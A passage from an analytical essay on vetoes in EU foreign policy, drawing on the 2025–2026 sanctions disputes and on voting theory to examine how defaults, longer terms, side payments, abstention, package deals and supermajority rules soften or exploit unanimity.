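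Foreign policy decisions in the European Union generally need the support of all 27 member countries. In 2025 Slovakia held up a package of sanctions on Russia for weeks while seeking guarantees about a separate plan to end imports of Russian gas. That December, the other governments avoided some vetoes by using an economic emergency power to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen. This power requires only a qualified majority, which normally means 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population.

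The vetoes continued after Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister whom many diplomats blamed for such trouble, lost power following an election in April 2026. Jozwiak's *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions* describes how countries cut back the next package in disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and an oil price cap. Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* reports that Slovenia blocked a joint statement in August criticizing Israeli settlement plans. Hungary's new government has also blocked progress on Ukraine's application to join the EU. We would expect this from the approval arithmetic, since removing one frequent objector leaves 26 other countries that can each object occasionally.

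Around the start of September, eleven countries asked the EU to rely less on vetoes. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* explains that the EU treaty allows a switch to qualified majority voting on more foreign policy questions, except those with military implications. But the switch itself requires unanimity, and Euractiv notes that smaller countries see their veto as a possible lifeline.

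France and Luxembourg signed the letter. That month, they also held up the renewal of sanctions on about 3,000 people and organizations. The sanctions would lapse unless every country agreed to extend them. The Express Tribune's *EU renews Russia sanctions* (2026) reports that France wanted the metals tycoon Alisher Usmanov off the list, citing national security. Luxembourg then asked the same for Mikhail Fridman, who has a $16 billion claim against it. Latvia objected to removing them. Envoys postponed the deadline by a week and reached a deal on the last day, September 22. They dropped both men and renewed the other listings for three years instead of the usual six months. Latvia abstained, as did Belgium, according to The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026).

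France and Luxembourg weren't necessarily inconsistent. Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning applies to people choosing a rule for many future decisions. A country can want fewer vetoes overall and still use its own when a particular decision matters to it.

### Softening a veto

The sanctions deal combined several devices that groups use to get past vetoes. They affect the members' safety in different ways.

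The first is the default, meaning what happens if members don't agree. When a policy expires automatically, members can't keep it by refusing, so Latvia had to choose between a list without the two men and the risk of no list at all. A member who cares less about the policy than the others can demand a concession at every renewal. The group then keeps the same policy but gives up something more each time, which is close to a money pump run by one of its own members.

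Longer terms reduce this danger. If each of 27 countries independently approved each renewal with probability 0.99, the sanctions would survive one vote 76% of the time, but they would survive three years of half-yearly renewals (six votes) only 20% of the time. But longer terms can also make mistakes last longer, because removing someone from the list early requires unanimity too.

Side payments keep every member safe as long as each can refuse the offer. Latvia's prime minister said that France had agreed to start talks about Latvia joining a French nuclear deterrence initiative. That may have made the deal easier to accept. But members who expect to be paid for their consent have a reason to invent objections, and outsiders can pay them too.

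Abstention lets a member disagree without stopping the others. It is safe if the abstaining member doesn't bear the consequences, but if abstaining members still share the costs, a group can drain them one at a time while they abstain. Under the EU's "constructive abstention", which the eleven countries want to use more, a country can declare that it won't apply a decision itself. Latvia said it would look to impose its own sanctions on the two men, but it couldn't keep them on the EU's list.

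A package deal preserves the veto's protection if members vote on the whole package and its parts take effect together. It can also secure gains from proposals that members would veto separately, such as two bets that guarantee a profit only when combined. But packages also let members block one issue to win concessions on another, as in the Sejm. The eleven countries want governments to stop linking issues that have no real connection. That would reduce this kind of blocking, but it would also prevent some useful bargains, since a concession on an unrelated issue may be all a small country can ask for or offer in return.

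A group can also keep some veto power without requiring unanimity. If a proposal needs 25 of 27 votes, the majority cycles that make pumps possible need at least 14 options, whereas three can be enough if it needs only 15 votes. A group with a budget has far more than 14 options, so it would be safer to give one trustee a permanent veto over spending and otherwise decide by majority. If each member independently approved 90% of proposals, about 90% would pass. But the other members would have to accept being outvoted, and Kagel's experiment suggests that a trustee who also shares in the gains would claim more than an equal part.
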